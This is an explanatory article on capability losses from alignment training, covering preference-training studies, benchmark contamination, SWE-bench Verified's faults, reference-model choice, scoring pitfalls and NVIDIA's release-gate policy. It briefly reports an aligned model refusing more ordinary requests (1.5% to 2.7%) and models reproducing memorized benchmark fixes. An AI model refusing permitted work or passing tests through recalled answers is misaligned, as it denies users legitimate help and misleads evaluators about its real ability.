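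A third cause is a change in answer format. Suppose the correct answer to a passage question has three words, and an aligned model includes all three in a full sentence of twelve words. Recall is 100% but precision is only 25%, so the F1 score is 40. Some of InstructGPT's loss on SQuADv2 could come from this change, since people tend to like full sentences, but the published scores don't show how much.

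A change in format can also raise a score. The model that Raj and colleagues trained gained 36 points on the MATH benchmark, which is scored on the final answer in a marked box. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only slightly, from 91.1% to 92.6%. Multiplying the 36.4-point rise in boxed answers by the original 91.1% accuracy gives about 33 points, nearly all of the improvement. A benchmark score can therefore change a lot without much change in how well the model does mathematics, although this does not prove that the original unboxed answers were correct.

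### Preference training and three office tasks

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurement. It tracks three skills through preference training in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with about 4 billion parameters. All the tasks concerned company filings with the US financial regulator. Yuan first fine-tuned the model on 862 example conversations, and the resulting supervised checkpoint serves as the reference model.

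In 378 of the preference training pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shorter version without the numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171 pairs, both answers were tool calls, and the rejected one named the wrong tool.

Yuan used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that divides each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, written $|y|$, so that long answers don't win on length alone. The preference margin for a pair is

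$$m=\beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

with $\beta=0.5$. As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_0$ is the supervised checkpoint. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-0.5\cdot\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The last term, the retention term, keeps the preferred answer likely. It guards against a problem with ordinary DPO, which can make both the preferred and the rejected answer less probable.

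The margin rose from zero to about 7 over 180 training steps. With $\beta=0.5$, that is a difference of 14 nats per token. Preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, so nearly all of the margin came from suppressing the rejected ones, whose tokens became about a million times less likely on geometric average. The margin was almost the same on 98 pairs that Yuan had kept out of training, so the training was a complete success judged by its preference data alone.

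Yuan repeated the run with eight random seeds and tested each model on 160 items per task. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Task | Required output | Training pairs for this task | Before | After | Change | Range over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date from a passage, as JSON | 0 | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| Tool calls | Tool name and arguments, as JSON | 171 | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
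| Routing | One of five fixed labels | 0 | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

Before the main run, Yuan decided to treat a skill as preserved if the data showed a change of less than 5 points in either direction. Extraction met that standard. Tool calls narrowly missed it because one of the two confidence intervals extended to −5.31. Routing missed it by a wide margin with every seed.

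The two parts of the routing loss developed differently:

| Point in training | Margin | Correct | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| Margin near 1 | 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| Margin near 3 | 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Margin near 5 | 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| End | 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Most invalid labels were made up in the style of the valid ones, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". They peaked in the middle of training and then declined. Wrong choices among the five valid labels kept increasing, so the slight recovery in accuracy came entirely from better formatting. A developer who fixed the format at the end, for example by forcing the model to choose a valid label, would still have a model that routed worse than the supervised checkpoint.

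The margin may not have caused the damage, since routing had already dropped 8.6 points by step 20, when the margin was below 1. Yuan used a constant learning rate with no warm-up, so abrupt first updates could explain some of that early drop.

### Why missing preference data does not predict the loss

A lack of examples in the preference data did not reliably predict which tasks would get worse. Neither extraction nor routing had any examples, but extraction was almost unaffected. Tool calls had 171 training pairs and still lost accuracy. The pairs taught the model to choose the right tool, and only 7 of the 45 lost answers (counted across all seeds) named a wrong one. Another 35 named the right tool but gave the wrong ticker symbol for the company.

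Yuan favors the explanation that style mattered more than coverage. Most of the preference data rewarded long, detailed prose, which is very unlike a bare routing label. But extraction performance may have persisted for other reasons. At least 81 of the 160 extraction items shared a company and filing section with the source of a preference pair, so the model had seen related material. The retention term may also have helped. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

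Yuan also measured how the probability of correct answers changed. The log probability per token fell by 0.15 nats for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing, so a typical correct token became about 86%, 35% and 23% as likely as before. Tool calls lost nearly as much probability as routing but far less accuracy. This may be because the model always wrote its most probable token in these tests, so a correct token could lose much of its probability and still rank first. A fixed structure such as JSON leaves few plausible alternatives at most positions. Accuracy can therefore hold steady while the model moves closer to making mistakes.

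A model may get worse at a task even when the reward covers it. In a later round of training, Raj and colleagues replaced their automatic checks with a learned judge that scored the whole answer, including answers in Indian languages. The model then became much worse at extracting answers from Indian-language passages. They suspect that the judge scored elaborate answers higher than short exact ones, but they haven't measured this.

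Yuan's result comes from a narrow setting, with one small model, artificial preferences that were easy to tell apart, and three tasks that require exact outputs. Training changed only 0.034% of the parameters, in 8 of the 32 layers, and Yuan did not run a comparison without the retention term. The study also depended on careful scoring, because strict text matching would have shown a collapse in extraction midway through training when the model had only changed how it wrote section names. The result shows that a training run can look perfect on held-out preference pairs and nearly harmless on one task while lowering the routing score by 30 points. The eight seeds make chance an unlikely explanation, and the six that Yuan ran after fixing the analysis plan give a slightly larger routing loss of 32.5 points.

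### Evidence of little or no cost

Anthropic's early experiments suggested that the alignment tax would disappear as models grew. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment methods did not reduce the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models scored much lower after the training. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored about the same when the prompt had worked examples and higher when it had none, and the team called these gains alignment bonuses.

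That pattern suggests that the large models had mainly become better at understanding what a question required. The advantage disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, which give a base model the same information. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in programming, which was almost absent from their preference data. Reinforcement learning improved the larger code models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but a base code model with a well-designed prompt did slightly better. The experiments are therefore good evidence that alignment did not damage these skills in large models, but weaker evidence that it improved them.

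The effect of model size is also less clear than it looks, because Anthropic collected the human feedback with its 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues point out that the data therefore suited the large models better than the small ones.

OpenAI reported a similar result for a much stronger model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the aligned one on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The averages are 73.7% and 74.0%. Single exams moved in both directions:

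| Exam | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT reading | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this change in scores is surely due to chance. The SAT writing test had 44 questions, so its drop of almost 7 points amounts to three answers. OpenAI left out free-response questions because the aligned model's skill at following instructions would have made the comparison unfair. That was reasonable, but it removed tasks in which the model writes its own answer, the kind on which InstructGPT had lost the most.

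*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares the same two models but reports that the base model did 3–5% better than the released one across 14 medical datasets. The models' size and training can't explain why only this comparison shows an alignment tax, so the difference must come from the questions, the prompts or the scoring.

In 2026, OpenAI researchers tested whether a deliberate effort to improve a model's character would cost capability. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They compared the result with a model that had used the same amount of computation on the standard mix alone:

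| Benchmark | Standard mix | With 5% beneficial-trait data | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

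Two of the gains are clearly larger than chance would produce, and none of the four scores fell. This is strong evidence that adding the new data did not harm these skills. It had a small drawback elsewhere: the model refused 2.7% of requests in ordinary conversations, up from 1.5%, which a science or coding benchmark would not show.

Developers can also begin alignment during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. The documents reduced the base model's share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in scenarios that offered an aligned and a misaligned action. After all the models received the same further training, those trained with the documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks than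 those trained without them.

The average drop in capability was small, and Tice and colleagues describe it as minimal. But the version that received the documents throughout pretraining fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, though its instruction-following score didn't change. Versions that received the documents only near the end of pretraining kept most of their ARC-Easy score but lost 6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of these differences may be random, because each model took about 20,000 hours of computation on high-end chips and the team could not repeat the runs with other seeds.

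### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains less of the capability loss than the Anthropic results suggest. On HellaSwag without worked examples, Anthropic's aligned model with 52 billion parameters beat its base model, while OpenAI's with 175 billion fell from 78.1% to 74.3%. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven open models, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They measured 28 benchmarks before and after and found no consistent relationship between size and capability loss.

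One example shows how a large model can appear to lose nothing in training. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7% on instruction following, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. (These are percentages of the original score, not percentage points.) Large models probably do lose little or nothing on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, which the most reassuring studies mainly measured, but this doesn't extend to multilingual work, reading tasks with exact answers, or output formats.

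How much capability a model loses depends partly on the training method. Thede and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions caused an average loss of 12.7%, while DPO caused a loss of less than 3%, even when they matched the training conditions. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning restored some of the lost capability. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. A plausible reason is that supervised training moves the model toward text that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives.

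Still, neither DPO nor reinforcement learning reliably preserves capabilities. Yuan's routing loss came from DPO. InstructGPT lost far more on SQuADv2 after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, and Raj and colleagues also measured Indian-language losses from reinforcement learning. The reward and the length of training probably matter as much as the type of algorithm.

The data mix seems to have more influence on which skills get worse than on whether any do. Raj and colleagues trained a second model from the same supervised checkpoint, adding Indian-language instructions and a reward for answering in the right script. The second model gave the exact answer 32.0% of the time on XQuAD in Indian languages, compared with 12.9% for the first, but scored about 13 points lower on a coding benchmark and 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro. The two recipes differed in several ways, so it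 is unclear which change was responsible. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with a general-purpose mix and also found that some skills held up better and others worse.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of reference model. The InstructGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic comparisons use a base model as the reference, so they measure the capability lost over the whole alignment process. Yuan uses a supervised checkpoint, and Thede and colleagues use finished aligned models, so their figures leave out any capability lost in earlier training.

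The comparison by Jagadeesh and colleagues measures only the effect of adding beneficial-trait data, because its reference model had also gone through reinforcement learning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores 80% on reading before this stage. Afterwards, the version trained on the standard mix scores 72% and the version with beneficial-trait data scores 74%. The comparison would show a gain of 2 points, but users of the earlier model would still see a loss of 6. The OpenAI result therefore supports adding beneficial-trait data to a training run a developer already plans. Finding out whether the run as a whole lowers the model's scores requires scores from before it began.

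## Choosing the benchmarks, the reference model and the scoring

Studies disagree about how much capability models lose in alignment training, partly because researchers tested different skills, compared the aligned model with different earlier models and scored answers differently. A developer who builds a regression gate has to make the same choices. Poor choices can lead the gate to block a sound candidate or pass a damaged one, whatever the tolerance.

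### What makes a benchmark useful in a gate

A gate benchmark should test a skill that people need, and the developer should be able to check the answers without the reward model or anything closely related to it. Answer keys and unit tests meet this condition, but a language model acting as judge may not. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models with openly published training data, describes using GPT-4.1 both to pick the better and worse answers for part of the chat model's preference data and to judge AlpacaEval 2. A model could therefore raise its AlpacaEval score just by learning to give the kind of answer GPT-4.1 tends to pick.

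Some of the benchmarks should cover skills that are missing from the preference data. The reference model should also score well above chance on each benchmark, so that a loss of skill is visible. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, a small model that had only been pretrained, scored 26.9% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. If this were the reference model, a candidate that had lost all of the model's knowledge could score less than two points lower.

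A benchmark is saturated when good models get nearly everything right. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model's score on MATH rose from 95.6 at the supervised checkpoint to 96.2 in the final 3.1 version, while its score on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics contest, rose from 66.2 to 78.1. If those changes were reversed, the model would lose about 12 points on AIME but only 0.6 on MATH, and a gate with only MATH would pass it. A saturated benchmark can still catch severe damage, as Yuan's routing test did when it showed the 30-point loss from a starting score of about 94%.

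Noise also affects the choice of benchmarks. The Olmo team ran its benchmarks three times on each of 14 models, and the typical standard deviation ranged from about 0.2 points on MMLU to 1.5 on the science questions in GPQA. For its base models, the team dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between favoring yes and favoring no. It kept CruxEval, which asks models to predict the inputs and outputs of code, but left it out of the average so that its noise would not obscure the other results.

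Adding more benchmarks is not free. Evaluation took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

### Development benchmarks and unseen benchmarks

A developer who keeps choosing data and settings by their effect on a benchmark will fit the model to that benchmark, even if no test question enters the training data. To measure this effect in Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used one suite of benchmarks during development and kept a second, unseen suite for the finished models. The second suite covered the same skills, apart from safety, and the team designed its prompts separately.

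These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, from the supervised checkpoint to the final version:

| Skill | Development benchmark | Change | Unseen benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 78.9 → 83.1 | GPQA | 43.3 → 48.0 |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard | 82.7 → 82.0 | AGIEval | 73.2 → 75.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 53.7 → 63.0 | DeepMind Mathematics | 49.7 → 49.8 |
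| Coding | HumanEval | 92.9 → 92.4 | BigCodeBench | 12.2 → 21.6 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval | 82.1 → 83.2 | IFEval-OOD | 26.8 → 27.8 |
| Average | | 78.1 → 80.7 | | 41.0 → 44.4 |

On average, the later training stages improved scores on both suites, but results for individual skills were less consistent. The model gained 9.3 points on MATH and almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. In coding, its HumanEval score fell very slightly, while its score on the harder BigCodeBench tasks nearly doubled. The 8-billion-parameter model's BigCodeBench score fell from 11.5 to 7.4, but the team used only 148 of the benchmark's problems, so the drop amounts to about six problems.

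Lambert and colleagues also retrained the 8-billion-parameter supervised model without certain parts of its data. Removing the mathematics data lowered the MATH score by 8.0 points and the DeepMind Mathematics score by 9.0, so the data also helped on the second test, which had played no part in the decision to include it. Removing the "persona" data, synthetic prompts that a language model wrote from the viewpoints of invented characters, lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 but slightly raised the IFEval-OOD score, from 17.6 to 18.0.

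IFEval tests whether a model obeys constraints that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. It has 25 types of constraint, and the team had written persona prompts for the same 25. IFEval-OOD uses 52 others, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The persona data apparently taught the model the 25 types without making it better at following new ones. A gate that used only IFEval would therefore block a candidate trained without the persona data because it scored 19 points lower, even though its general ability to follow constraints had hardly changed.

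All the models that Lambert and colleagues compared scored far lower on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, scored 34.5 on IFEval-OOD and 88.0 on IFEval. The team sees this as a sign that models generally overfit to IFEval. The gap alone is weak evidence, because IFEval-OOD's constraints may be harder. The persona experiment is more convincing because it changes the training data and keeps both tests fixed.

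Later open projects kept the split between development and held-out benchmarks. *Olmo 3* lists 43 tasks for developing its base models and four held-out benchmarks, one for each of four broad abilities. For long documents, it uses RULER for development and holds out HELMET. It also adds four unseen safety benchmarks, which Tülu 3 lacked. *OPEN-1B* reports development and held-out scores in separate columns.

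A benchmark counts as held out only for decisions made without using it. BigBench-Hard was a development benchmark for Tülu 3. The Olmo team held it out when training base models, then used it to develop the reasoning models. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert estimates that commercial developers tune their models on about 50 priority evaluations, and says that none of them discloses which public benchmarks it held out.

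### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Even a carefully built benchmark is useful for only a limited time. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of an issue, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and filtered out the faulty ones. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but by February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it.

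OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the hidden tests reject correct fixes. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that are missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix fails if it uses another name. Other tests check for features that are not in the description.

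About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

Some models had memorized information about the benchmark problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included that parameter as recalled from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so from a problem's identification number alone.

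OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later withdrew that recommendation too, after finding that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

These faults do less harm in a regression gate than in a public ranking, because the candidate and the reference model face the same broken tests. If 16% of the problems are unsolvable, a 10-point loss on the others lowers the overall score by 8.4 points. Memorized answers are a bigger worry. If both models were built on the same base model, they have probably memorized the same fixes, and the candidate may keep reproducing them even if it has become worse at programming.

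### Leaks into the training data

Leaked test questions distort the comparison with the reference model most when they are in the alignment data, because then they help only the candidate. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's chat model. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

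To see how much such a leak could matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies of half the ZebraLogic questions, with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on those questions and by 6.5 on the half it had not seen, an average of 9 points. A leak with that effect could hide a real loss of 9 points from a gate. (The effect of the original leak may have been different, since reinforcement learning does not show the model worked answers.)

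Developers usually look for test questions that have leaked into training data by searching for shared strings of text. Lambert and colleagues flagged a training prompt if more than half of a test question's tokens fell within eight-token sequences that the two shared. Using this rule, they removed the 11.3% of one mathematics dataset that overlapped with the MATH benchmark.

The rule misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items that, whatever their wording, would teach a model to solve a test question. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried, including those published by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

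Training on reworded test questions can raise scores about as much as training on exact copies. Fine-tuning on either version of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning problems, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related set of mystery stories, but that comparison is weak because the model started barely above chance there. In a more realistic experiment, only 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded test questions, about the estimated rate in natural data, and scores on other MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

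Pairing each benchmark with a different test of the same skill helps developers spot misleading gains. If a candidate model improves on one test but not the other, the gain may come from leaked test questions or from tuning to that test, and it should not count as evidence that the model has kept the skill.

### Choosing the reference model

Each of the three possible reference models answers a different question:

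| Reference model | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What has alignment cost in total? | It needs different prompts from the candidate |
| Supervised checkpoint | What has preference training or reinforcement learning cost? | The comparison leaves out losses from supervised fine-tuning |
| Model now in service | What would current users lose? | Small losses can add up over many releases |

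For a release decision, the most relevant reference model is usually the one now in service, because that is the model users would be giving up. But if the tolerance is one point and each of five releases scores 0.8 points lower than the one before, every release passes and users end up with a model that is 4 points worse. The developer can catch this by also comparing each candidate with one fixed older release.

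The supervised checkpoint is more useful for finding the cause of a loss. It can also reveal a loss that users would never notice. If a developer moves to a better base model that adds 6 points in reading, and reinforcement learning then takes away 5, the candidate is still one point better than the model in service, so it passes. Only the comparison with the supervised checkpoint shows that reinforcement learning removed most of the improvement.

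The base model is the hardest reference to compare against fairly, because base and chat models respond so differently to the same prompt.

The developer should retest any reference model alongside the candidate rather than reuse an old score. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded its software, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that the same models scored significantly higher after the upgrade. A candidate tested after such an upgrade could look better than a reference model tested before it, even if the candidate were worse.

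### How scoring creates or hides a loss

Prompts alone can reverse the order of two models. People usually test base models with a few-shot prompt, which shows several solved examples before the real question. Chat models get an instruction. Lambert and colleagues tried both approaches on DeepMind Mathematics, and their instruction also asked the model to reason before answering:

| Model | Few-shot prompt | Chat instruction |
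|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 21.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the older Tülu 2 training | 21.7 | 13.6 |

If the Tülu 2 model were in service and the Qwen model were the candidate, the candidate would score half a point lower with the few-shot prompt and 41 points higher with the chat instruction. Both results are valid, but only the chat instruction is close to how people use a chat model. When the reference is a base model, the developer can run both prompts on both models and compare each model's better score.

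Developers also have to decide what counts as the model's answer. In likelihood scoring, the software picks the possible answer to which the model gives the highest probability, without the model writing anything. This takes little compute and involves no random sampling, but it can hide damage. Suppose that after a multiple-choice question, a model gives the correct letter a 2% probability, the other three letters 1% each, and the opening of a chatty introduction 95%. Likelihood scoring marks the model correct, although a user would see the introduction and might never get a clear answer. *Olmo 3* reports only generated answers for its models after alignment training, because these better match real use.

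Likelihood scoring can either show the model lettered options or measure the probability of each answer's full text. *OPEN-1B* scores most of its multiple-choice tasks both ways and reports the better result. Taking the better result is reasonable for small base models, which often can't handle lettered options, but in a release gate it could conceal a loss. If a candidate fell from 60% to 40% with lettered options but scored 58% with full text, the reported drop would be only 2 points.

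When a model generates its answer, the scoring program has to find it in the text. For MATH, Lambert and colleagues first looked for one particular closing phrase. Some models didn't use it, so the team also accepted an answer in a box or between the last two dollar signs, which mark formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX. The change raised some scores by up to 10 points.

Answer extraction also makes the Tülu 3 results on DeepMind Mathematics harder to interpret. The MATH problems had led the models to write in LaTeX, which DeepMind Mathematics does not need. Lambert and colleagues found that this often interfered with the models' reasoning and made the extraction program fail. Scoring errors, rather than weaker mathematics, may therefore be part of the reason the models did not improve on this unseen benchmark.

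Yuan describes a clear scoring error in the extraction task. Midway through preference training, strict text matching gave an average accuracy of 0.616 over eight training runs, while a scorer that treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same section of a filing gave 0.988. In the first run, strict matching marked 72 of the 160 answers wrong, but 69 of those differed from the correct answer only in how the model had written the section. Accuracy before preference training was 0.975, so a release check that used strict matching would have blocked a model that could still do the task.

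Yuan's more lenient rule is narrow. It reduces a section name to its number and any letter that follows, ignoring any added title. The letter matters because in a company's annual report Item 1 describes the business and Item 1A lists the risks, so a scorer that dropped it would accept the wrong section. Yuan also settled on the rule before the main set of training runs, which removed the temptation to loosen it until the results looked good.

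The strict score is still useful because a customer's software may break if it expects "Item 1" and the new model writes "1". Yuan's scorer sorts answers into four groups: exact matches, correct answers in a different form, wrong answers, and outputs in an unusable format. A developer can use these counts to tell whether the model has lost the skill or only changed its style, which is often much easier to fix.

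Limits on length and time also affect scores. When testing models after alignment training, the Olmo team allowed each one up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and noted that some rival models would probably do better with more. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained between 6 and 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, when testers made the time limits three to five times longer. Training can make a model's reasoning longer, so a candidate may hit the limit on problems it could otherwise solve. It helps to record how many answers the limit cut off. Those failures would also occur in the product if it has the same limit, but if it allows more, the score may understate how well the model will do there.

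Other settings can do similar damage. The Olmo team found that its reasoning models quickly broke down at the low sampling temperatures, which make word choice less random, that it had used to test older models. Lambert also describes three bugs in software for running the Kimi K2 model that kept its success rate at calling tools below 20%. Fixing them raised the rate to 99.9% without changing the model.

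### Do public benchmarks reflect real use?

Ouyang and colleagues argued that public language datasets do not reflect how customers used their models. In their preference data, about 57% of the customer prompts asked for generated text, such as a short story (45.6%), or for brainstorming (11.2%), and few of these requests have a single correct answer.

To back this up, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and asked contractors to compare the results with the team's supervised baseline. The contractors preferred the FLAN model's answers to the baseline's 29.8% of the time, the T0 model's 26.8% of the time and InstructGPT's 73.4% of the time.

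This is good evidence that public tasks make a poor training target, but much weaker evidence against using them as a minimum standard, because a release gate only checks whether the model has become clearly worse at them. A model that is excellent at reading comprehension can still be an unpleasant assistant, but one that can no longer read a passage accurately has a problem even if people like its stories.

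The customer data support having the gate. Summarization, classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up 12.2% of the prompts. If a candidate's success rate on these fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, the average over all prompts would fall by only 2.4 points. Slightly better creative writing could easily hide that drop, but a company that uses the model only to extract figures from contracts would see the full 20-point drop.

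The objection still has some force. A floor made of reading and mathematics questions does not protect the 57%, so a candidate could pass while its stories became dull. Benchmarks with checkable answers can also miss important parts of the work they test. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI abilities, had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and they would not have merged many of them. A candidate's code could therefore become harder to use while its benchmark score stayed the same.

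A floor can also become a target. *Olmo 3* reports that its team did not love the style of models that score well on AlpacaEval but, as a small laboratory, needed the attention that good scores bring: "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it." The same could happen with a gate if developers add training data just to pass it. The persona data shows that a score can rise by 19 points without the broader skill improving.

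Developers can make the pre-release check closer to real use by writing some of the tests themselves. Lambert and colleagues built a test covering 11 kinds of task, including rewriting, extraction and summarization. Professional writers wrote the prompts and reference answers. For most of these tasks a language model judged the answers, often by comparing them with the human reference. Its judgments matched people's 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (67%). OpenAI favors private tasks that experts write and trained reviewers grade. These tasks are less likely to leak but are expensive to produce. For open-ended writing, developers still need people to compare the answers, as the InstructGPT team did.

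## Turning benchmark scores into a release decision

Once a developer has chosen benchmarks, a reference model and a scoring method, each candidate has a list of score differences from the reference, usually some up and some down. According to NVIDIA, the team often then copies these differences into a spreadsheet, judges by eye whether each one is small enough, and declares "go" or "no-go." Two people could reach opposite decisions from the same spreadsheet.

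NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator, a software package for testing language models, replaces this judgment with a written policy and a command that applies it. Its documentation is detailed enough for a reader to follow a decision from start to finish.

### Inside NVIDIA's gate

The first of the gate's two inputs is a set of results for the reference model and the candidate, with a record for every question in every benchmark. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* specifies that each record contains the question's number and a score, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly in two of three attempts, the question counts as 0.67. NVIDIA calls the average over all questions "mean_reward", but it is a benchmark score and does not come from a reward model.

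The other input is the policy, a short text file in which the developer lists the required benchmarks and assigns each one a tier and a tolerance. A drop beyond the tolerance on a critical or supporting benchmark blocks the release, though supporting benchmarks usually have looser tolerances. Advisory benchmarks appear in the report but can't block the release. NVIDIA's sample policy allows a drop of 1 point on critical benchmarks and 1.5 points on supporting ones.

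The software matches the two sets of results question by question and gives each benchmark one of four statuses:

| Status | When it applies | Effect if the benchmark is critical or supporting |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The drop is within the tolerance | None |
| Breach | The drop is larger than the tolerance | No-go |
| Missing | The policy requires the benchmark, but one or both models have no results | No-go |
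| Insufficient evidence | The models have fewer than ten questions in common, or the per-question records are missing | Inconclusive, unless another benchmark has already caused a no-go |

The verdict is "go" only if every critical and supporting benchmark passes.

In NVIDIA's example of a failure, the candidate loses 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 points on GPQA. Both are critical. The table below adds three invented results to show the other rules at work:

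| Benchmark | Tier | Tolerance | Change in points | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Critical | 1.0 | −0.3 | Pass |
| GPQA | Critical | 1.0 | −1.5 | Breach |
| HumanEval (invented) | Supporting | 1.5 | −1.2 | Pass |
| AIME 2025 (invented) | Critical | 1.0, plus a relative limit | −0.5, from 10.0% | Breach |
| IFEval (invented) | Advisory | 1.5 | −9.0 | Breach, but does not count |

The GPQA result alone is enough for a no-go, and a 10-point gain on MMLU-Pro would not have changed that. If the developer had put GPQA in the supporting tier, the same drop would have been exactly at the tolerance and would have passed.

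Tolerances are easier to interpret as numbers of questions. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model that attempts each one once can solve two fewer than the reference and pass, but solving three fewer breaches the tolerance. A difference that small can easily be due to chance. NVIDIA's software calculates a confidence interval for each difference, but whether a tolerance is breached depends only on the measured drop.

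### The relative limit for low scores

A model that falls from 80% to 79% has lost about one in 80 of its correct answers. A model that falls from 10% to 9% has lost one in ten. NVIDIA's policy can therefore include a second limit for difficult benchmarks. If $T_b$ is the candidate's loss on benchmark $b$, as in the definition of the alignment tax, the benchmark is in breach when

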